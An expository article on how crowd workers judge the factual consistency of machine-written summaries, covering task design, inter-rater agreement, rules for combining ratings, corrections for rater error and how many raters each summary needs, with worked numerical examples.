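# Crowdsourced Judgments of Summary Factuality: How Many Annotators, How to Combine Them, and How Many Summaries to Test

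## What do crowd workers judge when they rate a summary's factuality?

Automatic summarization uses a computer program to shorten a document while keeping its main content. Early systems mostly copied sentences from the source. Since the mid-2010s, many research systems have written new sentences instead (abstractive summarization), and these systems make factual mistakes, such as attributing a quotation to the wrong person, confusing two numbers, or adding a detail that isn't in the source. To measure how often this happens, researchers have commonly paid members of the public, recruited online, to compare summaries with their sources and mark the faulty ones. A system's score is the share of its summaries that are not marked as faulty.

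These readers check whether a summary is factually consistent, meaning that its source document supports every statement in it. *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Dreyer, Liu and colleagues, 2021) uses "factuality" in this sense and distinguishes it from "objective factuality or universal truth".

### Consistency with the source and truth in the world

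Suppose a local newspaper prints this:

> The Harwick town council voted 6 to 3 on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge for repairs. Work starts in May. Mayor Ana Ruiz opposed the closure.

A summary is inconsistent if it contradicts the source document or adds information that a reader can't infer from it. "Mayor Ana Ruiz backed the closure of the Mill Street bridge" contradicts the article, and "The council voted to close the Mill Street bridge, built in 1931" adds a date that the article doesn't give. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) call the first kind of error an intrinsic hallucination, because it misrepresents material in the source, and the second an extrinsic hallucination, because it adds material from outside the source. Paraphrase doesn't make a summary inconsistent, so "Harwick's council has decided to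 shut the Mill Street bridge for repairs from May" is sound even though it rewords the article.

Even if the bridge does date from 1931, the summary is inconsistent because the article doesn't support the date. Conversely, if the reporter miscounted and the vote was 5 to 4, a summary that repeats the article's "6 to 3" is consistent but false. Raters therefore need only the article to check a summary, which is a large part of why crowd workers could do the job.

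Some researchers do not count every addition as a fault. Maynez and colleagues argued that outside knowledge is acceptable when it is true and improves the summary, though they noted that the field had no consensus on this. In their data, one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, more than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination, and most hallucinations were extrinsic. The strict rule did little harm there because over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were wrong. But models pretrained on large amounts of text had the highest share of true additions, so a consistency score will tend to understate how often their statements are true.

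### How a Mechanical Turk task worked

Most of the studies discussed here recruited their readers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks that closed permanently on 30 September 2026, according to Amazon's *FAQs* (2026). Amazon called the company, organization or person who posted tasks a requester, and a person who carried them out a worker. The requester wrote the instructions, set the payment and chose how many different workers could complete each task. After a worker submitted a completed task, the requester had 30 days to approve and pay for the work or reject it, according to Amazon's earlier *FAQs* for workers. Requesters could add a bonus for good work. Amazon also charged the requester 20% of the payment and any bonus, plus another 20% of the payment when ten or more workers did the same task, according to the last version of its *Pricing* page.

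Rejection mattered to workers because it lowered their approval rate, the percentage of submitted work that requesters had approved. A requester could shut out anyone below a chosen rate. Dreyer and colleagues admitted only workers with at least 100 completed tasks and an approval rate of 95% or more to their entry test; Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, asked for 1,000 approved tasks and 98%. The minimum number of tasks is there for a reason. Under the rules in Amazon's *Selecting eligible workers*, anyone with fewer than 100 submitted assignments counted as having a rate of 100%, so the percentage alone let every newcomer through. (That guide describes the rate as covering only work for the requester in question, whereas Amazon's reference for programmers defines it over all the assignments a worker has submitted.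 Researchers generally used the filter as if the wider definition held.)

### What the worker saw

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, describe a typical screen. It listed the summary's sentences on the left and showed the full article on the right. Workers labelled each sentence "correct", "incorrect" or "unclear". Because workers might not know the term "entailment", the researchers asked whether the sentence was "correct given the information in the article". To reduce searching, the interface highlighted the article sentence that shared the most words with the summary sentence. Workers earned $0.20 for labelling all the sentences in a summary.

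Wang and colleagues likewise showed workers one sentence at a time beside the whole article, and asked for a yes-or-no answer and a short explanation. Dreyer and colleagues narrowed the task further. Each worker judged a single sentence, picked at random with longer sentences more likely to be chosen, and saw the rest of the summary in grey only for context. Software had cut the article down to the nine sentences most similar to the one being judged. Workers were instructed to select "no" if the sentence contradicts the article (it puts a fire in Seattle when the article puts it in Portland) or adds a fact that the article does not mention (the fire broke out at 2am). These are the same two kinds of error as in the two faulty summaries of the bridge article. For a nearly identical task, Bražinskas, Liu and colleagues (2021) found in *Transductive Learning for Abstractive News Summarization*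 that the median worker took 30 seconds.

A system's factuality score depends on whether workers judge each sentence or the whole summary. If each sentence has a 5% chance of containing an error, independently of the others, a three-sentence summary has a 14% chance of containing at least one. The same system is 95% factual by sentence and 86% by summary, so published scores are comparable only if they use the same unit.

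### Why researchers turned to crowds

Around 2019, the standard way to score a summarizer was ROUGE, a family of measures counting the words and word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary written by a person. A factual error barely changes these counts. For example, "Mayor Ruiz supported the closure" shares four of its five words with "Mayor Ruiz opposed the closure". Wang and colleagues found that the version of ROUGE that counts word pairs had a correlation with workers' judgments of factual consistency of 0.18 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and 0.09 on the BBC collection that Maynez and colleagues also used.

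Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) had already argued in *Neural Text Summarization* that the field's evaluation methods tracked human judgment weakly and ignored factual correctness. They had five Mechanical Turk workers rate system outputs for 100 articles. ROUGE did not correlate significantly with the ratings of content or language, according to Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam's (2022) survey, *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*.

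Falke and colleagues also found that a higher ROUGE score did not mean fewer incorrect summaries. Of the three systems they tested, the one with the lowest ROUGE-1 score (39.5) produced incorrect summaries 8% of the time. The other two scored 40.9 and 41.5 and were incorrect 26% and 25% of the time, respectively. Three systems are far too few to establish a correlation, but the system with the highest ROUGE score produced about three times as many incorrect summaries as the one with the lowest.

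The obvious alternative was to have trained people read the summaries carefully, but that was expensive. Maynez and colleagues trained their annotators through two pilot studies, then collected three judgments on each of 2,500 summaries. These covered only 500 of the 11,334 articles in the test collection, because judging all of them would have cost too much. Falke and colleagues said they chose crowd workers to make the work more efficient. They acknowledged that workers have no training, that some errors are subtle, and that most summary sentences are correct, so a worker has to read many correct sentences attentively to find the occasional error.

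### Two summarizers and 100 articles

The running example is a small invented study in which researchers want to know which of two summarizers, A and B, is more often factually consistent. They draw 100 news articles at random and have each system summarize all of them, for a total of 200 summaries. Three workers read each summary and mark whether it is consistent with the article, yes or no.

A rating is one worker's answer on one summary. Three workers rate each of the two systems' 100 summaries, so the study collects 600 ratings. The workers who rate the same summary are its panel, and the panel size, K, is 3. The 100 articles are the test sample, and its size, N, is 100. An aggregation rule turns each panel's three ratings into one verdict; for now, the rule is a majority vote. A system score is the average verdict over a system's 100 summaries. Suppose A scores 88% and B scores 82%.

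Including Amazon's 20% fee, the study costs $144 at the $0.20 per summary that Falke and colleagues paid, or $720 at the $1 that Wang and colleagues paid. The study's size is also typical. Falke and colleagues tested 100 summaries per system, and *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2021) used 100 examples from each of two collections. Bražinskas and colleagues ran a larger study with a similar design, using two summarizers, 300 articles and three workers per summary, although each worker judged one sentence. Workers found 263 of one system's 300 sentences factual (87.7%) and 254 of the other's (84.7%), a difference that was not statistically significant.

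So does A's lead of six points mean that A is the better system? There are three separate reasons for doubt.

One source of uncertainty is the choice of articles. The researchers want to learn about news in general from a sample of 100 articles. A different sample might have included fewer of the long, crowded stories on which B makes mistakes.

The verdict also depends on which workers rate the summary. Some people are stricter than others, and some are tired or in a hurry. A two-to-one verdict might have gone the other way if three different people had done the task.

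Workers can also share errors, and adding more workers doesn't remove these. Suppose B often puts an invented date in a subordinate clause, where nearly every worker misses it. A majority would pass the summary whether three workers read it or thirty. The design of the task can cause shared errors too. If the software that trims an article drops the only sentence that supports a claim, the claim looks unsupported to every worker. Wang and colleagues told workers to mark ungrammatical sentences as not consistent, so an accurate but garbled sentence fails however many people read it. A larger test sample reduces the uncertainty about articles, and larger panels reduce the uncertainty about workers, but neither removes shared errors. If these errors affect one system more than the other, they can create a false gap between A and B or hide a real one.

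### Measuring agreement between raters

Researchers usually report how much their workers agreed. The simplest measure is the percentage of summaries on which two raters gave the same answer, but this can be high just because nearly all the summaries are factually accurate.

| | Rater 2: consistent | Rater 2: inconsistent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater 1: consistent** | 90 | 4 | 94 |
| **Rater 1: inconsistent** | 4 | 2 | 6 |
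| **Total** | 94 | 6 | 100 |

They agree on 92 summaries out of 100. Now suppose that neither had read anything, and that each had simply said "consistent" at random 94% of the time. They would have agreed on 0.94 × 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.887 of the summaries anyway. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the raters actually filled:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

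Kappa here is (0.92 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.29. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If the raters had agreed that 46 summaries were sound and 46 were faulty, and disagreed on the same eight, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.84.

The low kappa reflects real disagreement, since both raters flagged only two of the ten summaries in the table that at least one of them flagged. But it is a poor guide to how good the raters are, because kappa also depends on how many summaries contain errors. Suppose two raters each flag 80% of the summaries that contain an error (their catch rate) and 5% of those that do not (their false-flag rate), and make their mistakes independently. If half of the summaries are faulty, they agree 79% of the time and kappa is 0.58. If only one summary in twenty is faulty, the same raters agree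 89% of the time, but kappa falls to 0.33.

This form of kappa compares two fixed raters. On Mechanical Turk, a different group of three workers may rate each summary, so studies often report Krippendorff's alpha, which allows any number of raters and missing ratings. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected if all the ratings were shuffled among the summaries. For the table above, alpha is also 0.29, and it is sensitive to lopsided data in the same way as kappa.

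Wang and colleagues report an alpha of 0.51 for the CNN and Daily Mail summaries and 0.34 for the BBC ones. *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (2022) reports 0.53 for whether a summary contained any factual error, 0.56 for added information and only 0.19 for contradictions. Workers may find contradictions harder to recognize, or contradictions may just have been rarer in that sample; the coefficient alone doesn't show which. Bražinskas and colleagues report no coefficient, only that all three workers agreed on 521 of 600 tasks. If their final verdicts followed the majority in each task, alpha could be anywhere from about 0.49 to 0.71, depending on which verdict the majority chose in the other 79 tasks.

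Neither coefficient reveals errors that workers share, because three workers who all overlook the bridge's unsupported date agree perfectly. To find such errors, researchers need a standard from outside the crowd. Falke and colleagues created one by having two annotators from their own laboratory label 50 summaries.

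## How are several yes-or-no ratings combined into one score?

The comparison of systems A and B used a majority vote to turn three ratings into one verdict. Other rules are just as easy to defend, and they can change the result. Suppose that three workers, Dana, Eli and Fay, each read the same ten summaries, five from each system, and flag the ones they consider inconsistent with the article:

| Summary | Dana | Eli | Fay |
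|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | – | – | flag |
| A2 | – | – | flag |
| A3 | – | – | flag |
| A4 | flag | – | – |
| A5 | – | – | – |
| B1 | flag | flag | flag |
| B2 | – | flag | flag |
| B3 | – | – | – |
| B4 | – | – | – |
| B5 | – | – | – |

### Averaging, voting and unanimity

Averaging scores each summary by the share of its panel that approved it. A1 scores two-thirds because Dana and Eli approved it and Fay didn't, and A5 scores 1 because its whole panel approved it. A system's score is the mean of its summaries' scores, which is 73% for A and 67% for B.

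Counting approvals directly gives the same answer: A received 11 approvals in 15 ratings, which is also 73%. The two calculations always agree when every panel has the same size. If yᵢⱼ is 1 when worker j approves summary i and 0 when they flag it, then

(1/N) Σᵢ [(1/K) Σⱼ yᵢⱼ] = (1/NK) Σᵢ Σⱼ yᵢⱼ

because K is the same for every summary and can come outside the sum. With unequal panels the results can be far apart. If nine workers approve one summary and three workers flag another, the mean over the two summaries is 50%, but the pooled mean over the twelve ratings is 75%. Averaging within each summary first is usually the better choice, since a summary doesn't become more important by attracting more ratings. Bražinskas and colleagues avoided the problem. When they threw out a suspected spammer's answers, they collected replacements, so every panel still had three workers.

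Under majority vote, a summary passes if more than half of its panel approves it. None of A's summaries has two flags, so A scores 100%, while B scores 60%. Under unanimity, a summary passes only if every worker approves it, so A scores 20% and B still scores 60%.

A scores 7 points higher than B under averaging and 40 points higher under majority voting, but 40 points lower under unanimity. The results differ because A's four flags fall on four different summaries, while B's five fall on only two. A single flag doesn't change a summary's score under majority voting, but under unanimity it lowers the score as much as three flags would.

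### Weighting workers by their reliability

All three rules treat the workers as interchangeable. Fay flagged five of the ten summaries and Dana only two, so perhaps Fay's flags should count for less. But the researchers hired the workers to find out which summaries are faulty, and without knowing that, they can't tell who is right.

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, solved this problem for medical records, where several doctors may record the same patient's answers differently. Applied to summaries, their method works like this:

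1. Guess the probability that each summary is faulty, for instance from the share of its panel that flagged it.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and use them to estimate the overall error rate and each worker's catch rate and false-flag rate. A summary with a probability of 0.67 counts as two-thirds of a faulty summary and one-third of a sound one.
3. Use the new rates to recalculate the probability that each summary is faulty.
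4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Statisticians call this expectation-maximization, or EM, and the crowdsourcing company Toloka includes a version in its software library.

Ten summaries are far too few for step 2. Suppose, then, that the three workers also rated several hundred others, and that the method put the overall error rate at 20% and the workers' rates at these values:

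| | Catch rate | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Eli | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Fay | 0.50 | 0.40 |

Step 3 compares two explanations of each row: the summary is faulty, or it is sound. Eli and Fay flagged B2, but Dana didn't. The probability that a summary is faulty and gets this pattern of ratings is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005. The probability that it is sound and gets the same pattern is 0.8 × 0.98 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.031. The chance that B2 is faulty is therefore 0.005 / (0.005 + 0.031), or about 14%, even though two of the three workers flagged it. For A4, which only Dana flagged, the same calculation gives 84%. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) point out in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* that a worker who flags sound and faulty summaries equally often has no influence. That worker's rating multiplies both probabilities by the same amount.

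If researchers count every summary with a probability above 50% as faulty, each system has one faulty summary and the two are tied. If they average the probabilities instead, A leads again:

| Rule | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 73% | 67% |
| Majority vote | 100% | 60% |
| Unanimity | 20% | 60% |
| Dawid–Skene, one verdict per summary | 80% | 80% |
| Dawid–Skene, probabilities averaged | 82% | 77% |

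Summarization researchers have more often used MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation), which Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*. Both Bražinskas and colleagues and Falke and colleagues merged their ratings with it. MACE assumes that ratings arise as follows:

1. Each summary is faulty or sound with equal probability.
2. For each rating, the worker either does the job or spams. Every worker has their own probability, θ, of doing the job.
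3. A worker who does the job gives the right answer.
4. A worker who spams answers without regard to the summary, flagging it with a fixed probability, h, that is also particular to that worker.

The software then searches for the values of θ and h that best explain the observed ratings. It can do this with EM. Because EM may settle on a poor solution, Hovy and colleagues ran it from 100 random starting points and kept the best result.

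People who do try still miss factual errors, and Hovy and colleagues acknowledged that the third assumption doesn't describe Mechanical Turk. With yes-or-no ratings, though, it does less harm than one might expect, because MACE can still match any worker who flags faulty summaries more often than sound ones. Under MACE, a worker's catch rate is θ + (1 − θ)h and their false-flag rate is (1 − θ)h. An honest worker who misses half of the errors and never raises a false alarm therefore looks the same as someone who works half the time and clicks "consistent" the other half. The first assumption matters more. MACE starts every summary at a 50% chance of being faulty, while Dawid and Skene's method estimates the share of faulty summaries from the ratings. With the same three workers, starting at 50% raises the probability that B2 is faulty from 14% to 39%.

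Hovy and colleagues compared MACE with majority voting on 800 pairs of texts. Mechanical Turk workers had judged whether one text in each pair followed from the other, a task close to checking a summary. Majority voting gave the right answer for 90% of the pairs and MACE for 93%. In *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation*, Paun, Carpenter and colleagues (2018) reproduced both figures and measured 92% for Dawid and Skene's model. On two smaller collections, they found practically no difference between the models and voting.

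Those experiments had ten ratings per item, whereas many summarization studies have three. Factual errors are also rare, so there is little evidence about any one worker's catch rate. The median worker on the text pairs rated 20 pairs. If a worker rates 20 summaries and 10% are faulty, the estimate of that worker's catch rate is based on about two faulty summaries.

A more serious problem is that both models assume workers err independently for a given true answer. In a master's thesis at McMaster University, Torrance (1994) simulated groups in which some observers' errors were linked. The models usually underestimated the error rates of those observers and overestimated the error rates of any independent observers in the same group. For example, if Eli and Fay both overlook invented dates that Dana catches, a model can overestimate how often Dana raises false alarms.

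### Combining workers and combining sentences

Studies that collect ratings sentence by sentence need two rules, one to combine the workers and another to combine the sentences.

Wang and colleagues collected their ratings to test QAGS, an automatic measure that generates questions from a summary and checks whether the article and the summary give the same answers. They took the majority vote of three workers on each sentence and scored each summary by the share of its sentences that passed. Later papers that reused these ratings, such as *Zero-shot Faithfulness Evaluation for Text Summarization with Foundation Language Model* (2023), kept this rule. Falke and colleagues used MACE to merge nine workers' labels for each sentence, then labeled a summary incorrect if any of its sentences was incorrect. A three-sentence summary with one incorrect sentence scores 67% under the QAGS rule and zero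 under Falke and colleagues' rule.

The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose two systems each write 100 summaries of three sentences. The first has 24 faulty sentences, each in a different summary, and the second has 30, all in the same ten summaries. The QAGS rule gives them 92% and 90%, while Falke and colleagues' rule gives them 76% and 90%. Both rules are valid, but Falke and colleagues' is more useful to an editor who has to discard any summary containing an error, and the QAGS rule is more useful to someone counting mistakes per page.

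The order of the two steps also matters. Suppose Dana flags only the first sentence of a summary, Eli only the second and Fay only the third. If the workers' ratings are first combined by majority vote on each sentence, no sentence is flagged, and the summary gets a perfect score under either rule. Yet all three workers believe the summary contains an error, and they would all have flagged it if asked about the summary as a whole.

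Some studies let workers choose from more than two answers. In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), Mechanical Turk workers chose among a major error, a minor error and no error. The researchers took the majority of three ratings and reported the share of summaries with no error. With three options, three workers can each give a different answer, leaving no majority.

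### What an average of the ratings estimates

Yes-or-no ratings can be averaged instead of put to a vote. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) asked three Mechanical Turk workers whether each summary was faithful to its article and averaged their answers. They used 100 articles from the CNN and Daily Mail collection and 100 from the BBC collection. A version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions scored highest on both, with 0.99 on the first and 0.97 on the second. The collections' own reference summaries scored 0.84 and 0.37.

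A score of 0.99 means that workers flagged about 1% of the summaries they read, which isn't the same as an error rate of 1%. Write π for the true share of faulty summaries, s for the catch rate and f for the false-flag rate. Workers flag a share s of the faulty summaries and a share f of the sound ones, so the expected flagged share is

p = πs + (1 − π)f = f + π(s − f)

With s = 0.6 and f = 0.1, a system with a true error rate of 10% has a flagged share of 0.06 + 0.09 = 15%, and a system with a true error rate of 20% has a flagged share of 0.12 + 0.08 = 20%. The 10-point gap in true error rates becomes a 5-point gap in flagged shares.

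When both systems have the same s and f, the first f in the formula cancels when one score is subtracted from the other, and the measured gap shrinks to s − f times the true gap. In MACE, a worker's catch rate minus their false-flag rate equals θ, so this factor is θ. Averaging more ratings doesn't restore the lost part of the gap, because the average converges to p.

In this example, the flagged share is five points too high when the true error rate is 10%, exactly right at 20%, and too low above that. In the notation used here, the flagged share is exactly right when π = f / (f + 1 − s). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the same result for language models that grade other models' answers.

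As long as workers flag faulty summaries at least as often as sound ones, the flagged share can't be lower than f. A score of 0.99 therefore means that Zhang and colleagues' workers had a false-flag rate of around 1% or less on that model's summaries, but their catch rate could have been almost anything. If they never flagged a sound summary, the score would be the same whether 1% of summaries were faulty and workers caught them all, or 5% were faulty and workers caught one in five. The second possibility is worth taking seriously because *STORYSUMM* (2024), a study of short-story summaries, warns that Mechanical Turk ratings make summarizers look much more faithful than they are.

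### Correcting for workers' mistakes

If s and f are known, solving the formula for π recovers the true error rate:

π = (p − f) / (s − f)

Rogan and Gladen proposed this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It converts a flagged share of 15% to the correct share, (0.15 − 0.10) / 0.5 = 10%.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. If one worker rates each of 100 summaries and flags 15, the flagged share has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 3.6 percentage points. The correction divides by s − f, which is 0.5 here, and so doubles the standard error to 7.1 points. In general, the correction multiplies the variance, the square of the standard error, by 1/(s − f)², which is 4 here and would be 25 if s − f were 0.2. It also doesn't make a difference between two systems easier to detect, because it multiplies the difference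 and its standard error by the same factor.

Researchers rarely know s and f, and have to estimate them from summaries that experts have also labelled. Lee and colleagues give the resulting variance, which in the present notation is

Var(π̂) ≈ [p(1 − p)/n + π²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − π)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f)²

Here n is the number of summaries with one rating each, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of faulty and sound summaries in the expert sample. In the example, with an estimated error rate of 10%, the standard error rises from 7.1 to 11.6 points if experts label 50 summaries and find five faulty. Most of the increase comes from uncertainty about the false-flag rate, which affects the 90% of summaries that are sound.

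The expert sample must also use the same unit as the flagged share it corrects. A catch rate for individual sentences can't correct a flagged share for whole summaries, and *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of language models that check automated customer transactions, cautions against mixing levels. The correction also doesn't help when a checker flags nothing. If f is zero, the corrected error rate is then zero whatever the catch rate, so only independent human labels can show what the checker missed.

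So far both systems have had the same catch rate s and false-flag rate f. Now suppose A makes blatant errors, which workers catch 80% of the time, and B makes subtle ones, which they catch 40% of the time. The false-flag rate is 10% for both. If 15% of A's summaries and 20% of B's are faulty, workers will flag 20.5% of A's and 16% of B's, so B will look better even though it is worse. Correcting both with the average catch rate of 60% changes these shares to 21% and 12%, which doubles B's apparent lead.

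Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of reversal in real data. Language models graded two other models' answers to biology questions. One grader had an s − f of 0.09 for the first model's answers and 0.38 for the second's. Using one correction for both models could rank the worse model higher, with a confidence interval that made the result look conclusive. Fiedler recommends measuring s − f separately for each system before sharing a correction between them. Comparisons of summarizers may well need this precaution, because *STORYSUMM* found that newer models tended to make more of the errors it classed as hard and older models more of the easy ones.

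### When a majority vote hides errors

The usual argument for voting is that it cancels individual mistakes. Suppose three workers are each right 80% of the time and err independently. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³), and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the majority is right 89.6% of the time. With nine workers, the majority is right 98% of the time.

But this works only if each worker is more likely than not to be right about the summary in question. A worker who approves nearly every summary can be right 90% of the time overall and still miss most errors. If each worker has a 40% chance of catching a particular error, a majority vote of three workers catches it 35% of the time, and a vote of nine only 27%. Larger panels do worse because the share of workers who flag the summary settles near 40%, which is short of a majority.

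Averaging keeps the information in that minority, so four flags out of nine count for more than none, even though a majority vote would approve the summary in both cases. The table compares the rules for two systems with true error rates of 10% and 20%. The last column gives the number of summaries needed to detect the difference as reliably as perfect labels would. These numbers apply when workers err independently and the two systems summarize separate random samples of articles.

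| Each worker | Panel size | Rule | Apparent gap | Summaries needed (perfect labels = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, falsely flags 20% | 3 | Average | 6.0 points | 2.2 |
| | 3 | Majority | 7.9 points | 2.2 |
| | 9 | Average | 6.0 points | 1.4 |
| | 9 | Majority | 9.6 points | 1.2 |
| Catches 40%, falsely flags 5% | 3 | Average | 3.5 points | 2.7 |
| | 3 | Majority | 3.4 points | 3.7 |
| | 9 | Average | 3.5 points | 1.6 |
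| | 9 | Majority | 2.7 points | 4.3 |

When workers catch most errors, the choice between averaging and majority voting matters little. Voting makes the gap look larger, but the gap is no easier to detect with three workers and only slightly easier with nine. When workers miss most errors, averaging is clearly better, and going from three workers per summary to nine under a majority vote makes the comparison less sensitive.

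Some errors are harder to spot than others, and majority voting exaggerates the difference compared with averaging, which favors systems whose errors are hard to spot. If each worker catches an obvious error 90% of the time and a subtle one 30% of the time, the obvious error counts three times as much in an average. A majority of nine workers catches the obvious error more than 99% of the time and the subtle one only 10% of the time, so the obvious error counts ten times as much in a vote.

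When workers nearly always agree, the rules for combining their ratings give similar scores, but even a little disagreement can matter in a close comparison. In Bražinskas and colleagues' study, workers split on 79 sentences. If the majority had approved all 79, averaging instead of voting would have lowered the overall score by 4.4 points, the largest drop possible and more than the three-point gap between the two systems.

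An average doesn't classify any particular summary as faulty or sound. Researchers who need such classifications, perhaps to train an automatic error detector, can use the probabilities from Dawid and Skene's model or lower the number of flags needed to call a summary faulty. If one flag out of three is enough, a panel will catch 78% of the errors that each worker catches 40% of the time. If each worker wrongly flags 5% of sound summaries, the panel will flag 14% of them.

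## How many workers should rate each summary?

Adding workers makes the verdict on a summary depend less on who happened to take the task, but each additional worker costs the same and helps less than the one before. Falke and colleagues ran the most direct test of how many workers are enough to judge factual errors.

### Fourteen labels per sentence

In one study, two annotators from the researchers' laboratory labelled 50 machine-written summaries, 140 sentences in all, and merged their labels into one standard. The researchers then collected 14 Mechanical Turk labels for each sentence. They drew subsets of different sizes, merged each subset with MACE, and calculated Cohen's kappa between the merged labels and the laboratory standard. With at least three workers, kappa was between 0.6 and 0.8, which is conventionally called "substantial" agreement. Kappa levelled off at 0.74 with nine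 workers, and the researchers then used panels of nine to compare three summarizers.

The experiment is a small basis for a general rule. It covered 50 summaries from systems available by 2019, which copied much of their wording from the article, so a worker could often check a sentence against a single highlighted passage. The researchers don't say how many of the 140 sentences were faulty. If 14 were faulty and the crowd also flagged 14, an overlap of 11 sentences would give a kappa of 0.76, and an overlap of ten would give 0.68. Under the same assumption, a kappa of 0.74 has a standard error of about 0.10, which is half the curve's full range of roughly 0.55 to 0.75.

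The published curve has no error bars. Every point uses the same sentences, so much of the uncertainty would shift the whole curve up or down without changing its shape. Still, the plateau could easily begin at seven workers or at twelve. The right-hand end also looks steadier than it should, because any two subsets of nine drawn from 14 labels share at least four.

Other researchers drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same curve. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) cites it as showing that kappa reached 0.75 only with 12 labels per sentence. These researchers had tried crowdsourcing, found the agreement and quality too low, and labelled 1,434 sentences themselves. The two readings of the curve differ by 0.01, well within its uncertainty.

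### Twenty-four ratings of German forum summaries

In *Towards a Reliable and Robust Methodology for Crowd-Based Subjective Quality Assessment*, Iskender, Polzehl and Möller (2020) collected more ratings per summary, though not about factual errors. They used 50 summaries of discussions in a telephone company's customer forum, each answering a customer's question, such as where to find a customer number. On the crowdsourcing platform Crowdee, 24 workers rated each summary on nine aspects of quality, including grammar, focus and usefulness, from "very good" to "very bad". Another 24 people did the same in a laboratory.

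The two groups' average ratings of overall quality had a correlation of 0.93. To see how many workers they had needed, the researchers recalculated the correlation using from one to 24 crowd ratings per summary, and fitted a smooth curve to the results for each aspect of quality. For overall quality, the curve gives 0.73 with three workers, 0.88 with seven and 0.94 with 24. The "knee" of each curve, the point where it rises furthest above a straight line joining its two ends, came at seven to nine workers, depending on the aspect.

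A knee describes the shape of a curve and doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy. Its position also depends on where the curve ends. The knee of the fitted curve for overall quality would be at five ratings if the curve stopped at 12, and at ten if it continued to 50. Some of the fits were also poor. When the researchers shuffled the order of the ratings, the curve explained from 30% to 97% of the variation.

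In *Best Practices for Crowd-based Evaluation of German Summarization* (2020), the same team compared the crowd with two linguistics students, who had first met to settle their disagreements. The gains from adding workers leveled off at five to eight. A third paper, *Reliability of human evaluation for text summarization* (2021), shows more clearly how unreliable small panels can be. The researchers had three ratings of each summary from an earlier experiment and 24 from a later one. They repeatedly drew three of the 24 at random and correlated their averages with the earlier ones. The correlation ranged from 0.2 to 0.75, depending on the draw. When they split the 24 ratings into two groups of 12, the average correlation between the groups was 0.80 to 0.87 for most aspects of quality. They concluded that eight to ten workers match a laboratory study.

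That number doesn't apply directly to factuality. None of the nine questions asked whether the summary was consistent with its source, and for six of them the raters didn't see the source. The summaries were made up of sentences copied from the forum, so they were unlikely to contain invented facts. A five-point rating can also give more information than a yes-or-no answer. And the researchers picked summaries that ranged from very bad to very good, which raters can agree on how to order more easily than 50 similar summaries.

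### Why extra workers help less and less

Both sets of experiments produced curves that rise steeply and then flatten. A formula that Charles Spearman and William Brown each published in 1910 predicts this shape. It gives the reliability of an average of K ratings, meaning the correlation you would expect between the averages of two separate panels of K workers who rate the same summaries:

reliability = Kρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

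Here ρ is the reliability of a single rating, which is the correlation between two workers' ratings of the same summaries. It is also the share of the variance in single ratings that comes from differences between summaries. The rest, 1 − ρ, comes from differences between workers and from each worker's inconsistency. That inconsistency can be large. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, workers who repeated their ratings a week later changed them by an average of 0.92 points on a five-point scale.

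Averaging the ratings of K workers leaves the variance between summaries unchanged and divides the remaining variance by K. The reliability is therefore ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/K), which is the same formula rearranged. If ρ is 0.4, the remaining variance is 0.6 with one worker, 0.3 with two and 0.2 with three. Adding the second worker reduces it by 0.3, but adding the tenth reduces it by only 0.007. Three workers give a reliability of 0.67 and nine give 0.86.

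Krippendorff's alpha is a good estimate of ρ when there are many summaries and the ratings are yes-or-no. The table applies the formula to three published values of alpha. Two are the lower-agreement results from Wang and colleagues and *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback*, and the third is the latter paper's alpha for errors of any kind.

| What workers judged | ρ | 3 workers | 9 workers | Workers needed for 0.80 |
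|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a summary contradicts its source | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 18 |
| Whether a sentence about a BBC article is consistent | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 8 |
| Invented example | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 6 |
| Whether a summary contains any factual error | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 4 |

Like kappa, ρ falls when errors are rare, so a panel size that works in one study may be much too small in another, even with equally good workers. The 0.53 comes from data in which 71% of the summaries contained errors. For workers who catch 80% of errors and falsely flag 5% of sound summaries, ρ is 0.58 when half the summaries are faulty, and three workers are enough for a reliability of 0.80. When one in twenty is faulty, ρ drops to 0.33, and the same reliability takes eight workers.

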